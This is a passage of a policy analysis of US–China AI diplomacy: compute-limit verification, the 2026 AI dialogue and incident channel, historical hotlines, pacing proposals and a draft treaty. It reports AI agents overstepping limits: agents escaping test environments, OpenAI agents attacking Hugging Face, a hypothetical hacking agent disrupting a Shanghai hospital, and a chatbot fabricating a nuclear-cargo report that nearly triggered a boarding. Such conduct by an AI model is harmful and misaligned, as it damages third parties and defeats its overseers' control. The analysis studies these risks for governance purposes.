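They also suggest limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. To train one model together, the groups have to keep exchanging updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full update at 16 bits is about 2 terabytes. Sending it at 10 megabytes per second would take more than two days, whereas conventional training needs an exchange every few seconds. Text answers are so much smaller that the same connection could still serve huge numbers of customers. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method that exchanges updates about 500 times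 less often. If a normal training step takes 10 seconds, that means one exchange every 83 minutes, which the limit would still prevent. A developer that also compressed its updates fortyfold could just about train despite the limit.

Heavy computing after training is harder to verify. Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning to improve a finished model, which then spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for customers. An inspector who measures only power use or data traffic may not be able to tell the two uses apart. Counting these operations towards the $10^{26}$ limit, as SB 53 does, clarifies the rule but doesn't give inspectors a way to check compliance. Rerunning random samples of the work would help if the inspector could see enough of the code to know what the answers were for.

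A model can also become more dangerous without any more training, because its owner can give it more computing time for each problem or run thousands of copies at once. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect inspectors may have to monitor how developers use models as well as how they train them. They suggest securing a model's weights inside a data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This might work for a closed model, but inspectors would have to finish checking an open-weight model before its release.

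## The official dialogue and the AI incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI regularly and to set up an incident channel for warning each other when an AI system causes trouble. This is much more modest than inspections of this kind, on which they have not announced talks. Warnings don't require inspectors, and they could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if both countries keep racing. But by early December 2026, the two governments had published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

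### The Geneva talks

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Before the talks began, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without concrete shared aims they could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

The warning proved fairly accurate. When officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips. The Chinese side called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), and the Americans were also polite. But the two sides issued no joint statement and announced no joint project, and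 one assessment published on Geopolitechs described the meeting as a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue".

The delegations came for different reasons, which was part of the trouble. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's team, supported by the internet regulator and other technical agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included officials who worked on AI safety. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing mainly wanted to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had done in the past, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks. China also wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI rules, while American officials avoided the word "rules".

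The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it never took place under Biden. Some supporters credit the Geneva talks with the presidents' statement on nuclear weapons that November. The connection is weak because the officials in Geneva apparently did not discuss nuclear decisions, though the talks may have made it easier for the presidents to raise the subject.

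### From Beijing to Washington

According to World Journal, Trump and Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan in 2025. In May 2026, they agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. Bessent promised a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* noted that Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities. Trump sounded less certain than Bessent. He told Fox News that it was hard to propose guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but said in the same answer that he wanted some.

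Wang Zhiyuan describes an earlier near miss in a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), based on a CNN report of 18 September. In the spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, American special operations analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources for the story. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the case.

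Two days after CNN's report, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Within a week, the two governments had announced the incident channel. Wang thinks the near miss was the reason. The timing is consistent with this, but neither government has linked the channel to the near miss, and Xiao had proposed emergency contact points before CNN's report.

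Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He evidently thought the two countries could set up a way to report accidents without adding new limits.

### The two September texts

The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. They match so closely that officials probably negotiated the wording together:

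| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
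| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the two presidents had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump uses the term for all AI, so both texts should cover the same systems. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could read the term more strictly and argue that a chatbot misjudging a cargo ship was not an "SI incident".

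Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because officials had already held one. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry counted a discussion during the 20–23 September trade talks as the first session. The ministry gave the deadline for the next session as the end of November, which is clearer than "by November".

The omissions matter more than these differences. Neither passage defines an incident, names an office to contact, sets a time limit for a warning or gives a date for the channel to open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The White House gave specific amounts and dates elsewhere in the same fact sheet. China is to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in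 2027 and again in 2028, according to the copy in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

Bessent said future discussions could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China usually asks for a broader agenda that includes ethics and development. On 28 September a journalist suggested to the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the new arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. Guo did not directly dispute this, but repeated that the UN should have the main role and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet (2026).

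### Trade officials in charge

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks in 2024, but Bessent and He lead the new dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. Unlike the foreign ministry department involved in 2024, both men have their presidents' confidence and meet often enough that an AI session doesn't require a separate diplomatic effort.

It also affects what they are likely to discuss. Trade officials can sensibly compare how companies test their products or restrict access to them, but they are poorly placed to deal with a case like the cargo ship, which would have been a matter for the Pentagon and the Chinese military. Neither man runs an agency that examines frontier models. Wang points out that Bessent leads for the Americans, but no Chinese body has clearly taken responsibility for the incident channel.

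Chips appear to be off the agenda, since Greer said that export controls would not be part of the talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had recommended this in May, because discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The separation probably does help, and it prevents a repeat of the Geneva argument. But chips are the subject on which Beijing most wants American concessions, so Chinese officials may seek those concessions in the tariff talks and offer cooperation on AI safety in return.

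### What happened in November

Bessent said in his 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. He expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

There was some friction during preparations for the summit. By 16 November the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked whether the agreement would affect the summit, said that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to China News Service (2026). The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips the same day.

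Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, and Bessent afterwards described the understanding on human control of military decisions. It is unclear whether officials also held the AI dialogue session due that month. China's commerce ministry said the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The published accounts of the summit give no such details about AI meetings.

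The session may still have taken place. The September session was held during a round of trade talks, and the ministry disclosed it only after they ended. Officials could have done the same in Shenzhen. But the contrast with the Board of Trade suggests that AI was not the fastest-moving part of the relationship. The consultant George Chen told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results there might build trust.

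### How a warning would travel

Suppose it is 9 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, and a developer is testing an agent that can hack. The agent leaves its test environment and starts moving through the network of a hospital company in Shanghai, where it is early Saturday afternoon. Patient records become unavailable.

The developer can't warn anyone until it notices the problem, which OpenAI took days to do in the Hugging Face case. California's deadline could then give it up to two more weeks to report, and the report would go to a state office rather than the federal government. The Shanghai hospital company would have to tell Chinese officials within hours. The Chinese government could therefore know about the damage long before the US government knew that American software had caused it.

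This means each government has to be able to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as to admit them. A Chinese official should be able to ask whether an American system might be responsible, and someone in Washington should be able to find out by calling the likely developers. As Triolo points out, both governments first need domestic reporting rules. If the developers have told an American official nothing, he can only answer honestly that he doesn't know.

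If the developer notices within an hour and calls Washington, someone has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. Chan told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Triolo suggested a much lower threshold, an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Her categories would help officials plan, but in the first hours they may not know whether an incident is an accident or an attack.

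The threshold for reporting determines how many messages the channel carries. Wang cites a British organisation, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026. If the two governments passed on every such case, the duty officers would receive about ten a day and would soon stop reading them carefully. If only one in a hundred qualified, they would receive about three a month. But officials who must wait for proof of serious harm may not report an incident until the other government has decided that it is under attack. It would make sense to send minor cases in a routine daily message and reserve urgent calls for more serious ones.

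Wang reports that the two governments have not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. If each chose its own threshold, Washington might report escaped AI agents while Beijing reported only physical damage, and each would accuse the other of hiding incidents. A joint definition would avoid this, but the governments would have to negotiate it, and China insists on equal terms.

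Once Washington decides to send the warning, it needs someone to send it to. Triolo expects both governments to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutions. CAISI could provide them for the United States. China's association of safety institutes could do the same if it had the authority to contact a minister at any hour.

Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident. An early warning is more convincing than a late one, because a real attacker would lose the advantage of surprise by sending it. Say the officials initially see a 50% chance of an accident. They think the United States would warn them before they noticed the damage in 80% of accidents, but in only 10% of deliberate attacks. After an early warning, the chance of an accident rises to

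$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.89$$

If the explanation comes only after they complain, it is much weaker evidence of an accident. They might expect to hear it after 95% of accidents and 70% of attacks, so it would raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to only 58%.

Finally, both sides have to act. The developer can stop the agent and cancel any passwords it stole, while the hospital company disconnects the affected machines. The hospital's engineers will want to know which flaw the agent used, but telling them could reveal what an unreleased American model can do, and the same flaw probably exists in American hospitals. The Chinese may not want to describe the hospital's network. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. One partial answer is to send the hospital only what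 it needs to stop the agent, and to report the flaw to the software's maker, which can fix it for everyone.

In the other direction, if someone in a third country ran an open-weight Chinese model that got into an American hospital's systems, the developer could neither see it nor stop it, and so would have no early warning to send. As long as most leading closed models are American, the channel would therefore carry mainly American admissions of incidents, and some in Washington would come to resent it. Chinese developers could still contribute by reporting dangerous flaws they find in models they have already published.

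A warning helps only if all of these steps succeed. If the developer notices in time in 80% of cases, reports promptly in 70% of those, officials decide to send a warning in 60%, and the other side answers and understands in 50%, only about 17% of incidents lead to a useful warning. Even if a better telephone line raised the last figure to 95%, the total would rise to just 32%, because weak reporting at home would still limit it.

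### What happened to earlier hotlines

China and the United States set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998. A year later, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had used the wrong map and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week, and many people in China never believed the explanation. The AI channel could face the same difficulty, since blaming a software error would sound at least as convenient as blaming a map.

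On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing with the authority to discuss the collision. Chinese officials may have been unwilling to talk before their leaders had agreed on a position, in which case additional phone lines would not have helped.

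The two defence ministries also had a direct line by February 2023, when China refused the Pentagon's call about the balloon. China's defence ministry later said shooting the balloon down had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Chinese officials have long worried that arrangements for handling accidents safely will encourage the United States to send more ships and planes close to China. From that point of view, leaving a call unanswered is a way to tell the United States that it should not have been there.

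China does answer some calls. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart because American intelligence indicated that China feared an attack. Milley told him that none was coming, and the two spoke again in January 2021. Chinese leaders could benefit from those calls without making any public concession. An AI warning that helped a Chinese hospital would appeal to them for the same reason. A call asking Beijing to explain a Chinese attack would probably get a slower response.

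The US–Soviet hotline had a better record. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be ready to read. The two governments opened a direct link in August 1963. It carried only text, although it is popularly imagined as a "red telephone", to which Berkowitz says some people have compared the AI channel. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a careless translation and gave leaders time to consult. Operators tested the link every hour.

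The most relevant use of the Washington-Moscow hotline came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US planes heading towards the ship were going to help its crew. Soviet commanders could see the planes and might have thought the United States was joining the war. Ideally, an AI channel would also deliver an explanation before the other side had to guess.

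The Soviet arrangements also became more specific over time. A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. In 1988 the two governments opened permanently staffed centres in Washington and Moscow. The centres sent each other routine notifications about missiles, so their staff were used to communicating long before any crisis. China and the United States could similarly send a test message every day and practise with invented incidents, as in the exercises Xiao proposes.

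The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 until two days after the explosion, when Swedish monitors had already detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. A domestic AI accident would send nothing like radiation abroad unless the system reached a foreign network, so a government could more easily keep it secret.

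### Is the dialogue worth having?

Supporters mainly argue that talks make accidents less likely to be mistaken for attacks. Xiao considers sustained dialogue a strategic necessity because it could build technical confidence and keep competition from causing a crisis, even though it can't end the competition. After Geneva, Sun Chenghao and Zhang Xueyu likewise called for stable, regular channels. With regular meetings, officials would at least know each other before any of them had to explain an escaped agent. The cargo ship is a good example of an accident that could look like an attack, though the incident channel might not have helped. American officers would have had to ask Beijing about the ship while planning to board it, and few commanders would trust a hotline enough to give up surprise.

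McGuire doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith, but he told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand AI risks and build some confidence. He also thought the September results might be close to the most the present relationship could support. This middle position is reasonable because a channel for accidents requires much less trust than a limit on training.

Sceptics worry that each side will use the talks to collect intelligence. This seems exaggerated for incidents that have already reached the other country, because the victim can learn a good deal from its own computer logs without a warning from the other side. The worry is more serious for accidents that stay inside a laboratory, because reporting them could reveal to a rival what a new model can do. The governments could start with incidents that cross the border and leave domestic ones for later.

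Another objection is that talks let governments put off harder decisions. There is some evidence for this. The second round promised under Biden never took place, and Trump postponed tougher chip limits before meeting Xi. But the Commerce Department acted three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the prospect of talks did not delay it for long. The incident channel would also be useful without any further agreement, which makes it more worthwhile than a dialogue meant only to prepare for one.

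The objection about bargaining is harder to dismiss. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. Both countries had an interest in those subjects, but Beijing still treated the talks as something it could withdraw. In September 2026, however, its officials discussed AI despite the new American accusations about distillation.

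The link to trade makes such a suspension more likely. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He might stop meeting, and a channel that depended on them could close when each government was most inclined to suspect the other. The presidents could reduce that risk in Miami by naming a permanent office on each side and agreeing that the two offices will keep responding to each other regardless of what happens to tariffs.

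## Joint limits on AI development and who would gain

Neither the incident channel nor the dialogue obliges a developer in either country to slow down. Several proposals would, but an equal rule rarely has equal effects on two countries that start from different places. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 20. Three simple limits would have these results:

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Given up immediately |
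|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | Nothing |
| Halve both | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 | 50 and 10 |
| Equal cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 80 and 0 |

The ratio of the two sides' computing power matters more than the difference, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead, and a ratio of 5 to 1 gives a lead of about seven and a half months. The leader keeps that lead under a freeze or a halving and loses it under the equal cap.

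An American government could probably accept the freeze. It might also accept the halving, though its companies would have to idle half of the data centres they have just paid for, but it would refuse the cap. A Chinese government would like the cap but oppose the halving, because 10 units might not be enough to run the services its AI Plus plan promotes.

Beijing's view of a freeze should depend on what it expects to happen without one. If the leader would have grown to 300 units and the follower to 120, the ratio would have fallen to 2.5 to 1, and a freeze would deny the follower that gain. If the follower would have reached only 30, a freeze would keep it from falling further behind. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is many years behind, and a Chinese official who agreed should welcome a freeze. But few officials plan on the assumption that their own industry will fail.

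Countries have accepted unequal limits before. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. In return, the two Western powers promised not to fortify many of their Pacific possessions any further, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer in its own waters. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. China would want something comparable in return for accepting second place, and access to chips is the obvious thing to offer.

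Unlike limits on chips, a ceiling on how large or capable a model may be stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up. Chinese models trail by about seven months on average, so a ceiling at today's frontier could remove the American lead in less than a year. A speed limit preserves the lead. If both countries advanced at half their present speed, the follower would need about 14 months to cover the same ground. Washington should therefore prefer speed limits and Beijing should prefer ceilings. The best-known American proposals include one ceiling and one speed limit.

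### Pacing and chip controls together

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their central request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not say when anyone should use these tools to slow development. That probably helped the letter attract signatures, but it also means that a government could agree with the letter and change very little.

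Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had advanced much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also worried him. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

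1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if researchers used the time well. He was not asking anyone to stop training models.

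Amodei's third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped missiles. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China, protect models from theft and stop unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic had already argued in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies should not squander their lead in computing power.

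Chip controls can be compatible with negotiating joint limits on AI. Supporters of the controls argue that Beijing will accept limits only if it expects to lose the race otherwise, so Washington would be foolish to give up its main advantage before negotiating. But the controls are useful as leverage only if Beijing believes Washington would relax them in exchange for something. The January 2026 chip rule, which is meant to keep Chinese computing capabilities below American ones, gives Beijing little reason to believe this. Washington could instead offer China an agreement first and state explicitly that it would impose new controls only if China refused.

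The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four cases, which in the newspaper's view matches Amodei's plan, the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe removes the follower's incentive to catch up, but having fewer chips does not. If that is right, evidence about accidents would do more than chip controls to make China hold back. The model does not show how much evidence Beijing would need, or whether it would believe American evidence.

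A speed limit on AI development would be harder to check than a limit on missiles, and it is also hard to define. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports choosing how fast AI develops but complains that no one knows what that would mean in practice.

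At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed a more concrete version for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty.

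Lifland wants much more, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

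### Could the United States slow down alone?

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, because Chinese developers depend on American progress. They train on the outputs of American models and save money by waiting until others have shown which methods work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

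The same arithmetic suggests that a cut in computing power would set the leader back less than it sounds. If the leader in the earlier example gave up half its computing power and the follower gave up none, the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 2.5:1, and the lead would shrink from about seven and a half months to a little over four. MTS Live's *America First* holds that only one country can produce a frontier model, so it also considers whether Washington could slow AI progress alone.

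The argument for delaying releases depends on how much Chinese developers are still learning from products already on sale. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. If those defences last, a delay would keep much less from Chinese developers. Delaying releases also does nothing about accidents inside the laboratory. ChinaTalk acknowledges that such a delay isn't really pacing, since capabilities would grow as fast as before.

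It therefore seems that the United States could slow down without Beijing's consent only for a short time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a purely American pause would help for around six months, after which the nearest Chinese company would catch up.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their draft treaty would prevent anyone from building it until people knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. It sorts training runs by size:

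- Developers may not carry out a run above $10^{24}$ operations.
- They need approval and monitoring for a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and may use only approved methods.
- Smaller runs need no permission.

These limits are severe. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. People could keep using both models, but no one could train another like them.

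Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At a realistic speed of $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second per chip, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, four years from now the same chips would need about three weeks to match a model trained at today's upper threshold. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The treaty would make exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

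An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and both countries could also verify compliance independently.

The treaty would have no fixed end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had years of success at making AI follow human intentions, experts agreed that the methods worked, and there were strong protections against misuse. Scher and colleagues recognise that the treaty could collapse before then. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might decide that leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves was less dangerous than staying.

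Arms control treaties usually let a member leave after giving notice, which was six months under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and is three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Three months would be a long time for AI, because a country with 320,000 suitable chips could carry out $10^{26}$ operations in nine days. Notice would protect the other members only if inspectors stayed until the notice period ended. Destroying the chips would give much better protection, since rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using existing AI.

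The treaty sets an upper limit on AI development, so it favours the country that is behind. American companies could still use their extra chips to serve more customers, but not to train models better than those of Chinese companies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

The level of risk at which a government should sign depends on whether it is leading and how much it values parity. Suppose a country values leading at 100, parity at 80, following at 60 and a catastrophe at 0. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is $r$, the leader expects $100(1-r)$ from racing and 80 from the treaty, so it should sign when $r$ is at least 20%. The follower expects at most 60 from racing, so it should sign even if it sees no danger. If the leader values parity at 90, a 10% risk is enough. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% risk of extinction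 is unacceptable, but a president who thinks the winner takes everything would value parity at much less than 90. This calculation assumes that the follower expects to stay behind. If China thought it would overtake the United States, it might also refuse to sign.

### Answers from Beijing and Washington

Beijing dismissed Amodei's September essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also quotes the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and to shut China out of global AI governance.

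This reading has a good basis in the essay, since Amodei wants to slow China down with chip controls, but it leaves out that he wants to slow American companies too, including his own. A Chinese official could reply that slower American progress would also slow China, as Lifland and colleagues and ChinaTalk both argue. The essay's language probably made Chinese cooperation less likely. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger", and recommends talking about what both countries stand to lose.

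Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. By November he was talking about "moderate regulations" and joint guardrails with Xi. The two positions are compatible, because he could support tests for dangerous abilities while opposing any limit on how fast American companies develop AI. That opposition would rule out most of Amodei's plan and all of the draft treaty.

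David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argues that the leading companies can slow down without anyone's permission, and that legal liability already gives them a reason to avoid accidents. Liability might deter an American company from repeating the Hugging Face attack, because the victim could sue. It would deter a developer in Hangzhou much less, because an American court would struggle to collect damages there. It also comes too late for a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible.

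Others suspect self-interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from new competitors, and notes that METR, the evaluator Amodei recommends, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The complaint about competition is reasonable, because a rule that slowed everyone equally would tend to preserve the current ranking of companies, just as a limit on the speed of AI development would preserve the ranking of countries. The complaint is a reason for public officials to choose and pay the evaluators, as bank supervisors do, but it has little bearing on whether the danger is real.

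Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions the danger of a Chinese lead instead. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim about the consequences "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. If a small lead is worth little, parity is worth nearly as much, and the leader gives up less by agreeing to joint limits.

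The most common objection is that China would cheat. Amodei told an interviewer he hoped Trump and Xi would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post, called it "national suicide" to trust an enemy to keep such a promise, because nobody can detect AI work behind closed doors the way seismographs detect a nuclear test. This objection is fair for a secret state weapons laboratory but weaker against the draft treaty, which assumes that both countries will suspect each other of hiding chips and provides for searches. The blog post also considers only Chinese cheating, though Chinese officials would have the same worry about Americans.

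### After a violation

The draft treaty lets members respond to a forbidden project with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and disrupt it by other means if those fail. This might work against a small country. It is less clear who would punish China or the United States, since those two would run the Executive Council and each could presumably block action against itself.

The most believable punishment is for the other side to resume its own work, but this threat is unequal too. Suppose a forbidden run takes the leader 30 days with 100 units of computing power. The follower, with 20 units, would need 150 days. If the follower starts first and the leader finds out within 120 days, the leader can still finish by the time the follower does. If the leader starts first, the follower can't catch up even if it finds out on the first day. A secret run would use only part of a country's chips and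 take longer, which would give the other side more time to detect it and respond. Still, China would need another way to punish an American violation, and its controls on rare earths are the most likely option.

An agreement can survive an accusation of cheating. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The two governments already had a joint commission for such disputes. An AI agreement would need a commission that could resolve disputes within days, because developers could release several generations of models in six years. It would also need to treat accidents more leniently than deliberate cheating, or a developer that crossed a limit by mistake would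 have good reason to hide it.

### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose using export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment mainly against states outside the treaty, and offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. China would go from being the main target of chip controls to helping enforce them, which might be the treaty's greatest attraction for Beijing.

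Countries further behind would have more reason to object. The New Indian Express points out that every measure in Amodei's essay for slowing China would also slow India. A ceiling at $10^{24}$ operations would stop Indian developers from building models like those that American and Chinese companies already sell. India could keep using foreign models, but it would remain dependent on the United States and China, which would have written the rules.

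The United States and China are building separate groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with allies including Japan and South Korea, to secure supplies ranging from minerals to chips. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai and an emphasis on helping developing countries. For now the two groups probably make a joint limit harder, because a country that one group tries to restrain can turn to the other. China also objects to exclusive technology clubs, and Pax Silica's members have little reason to help a competitor.

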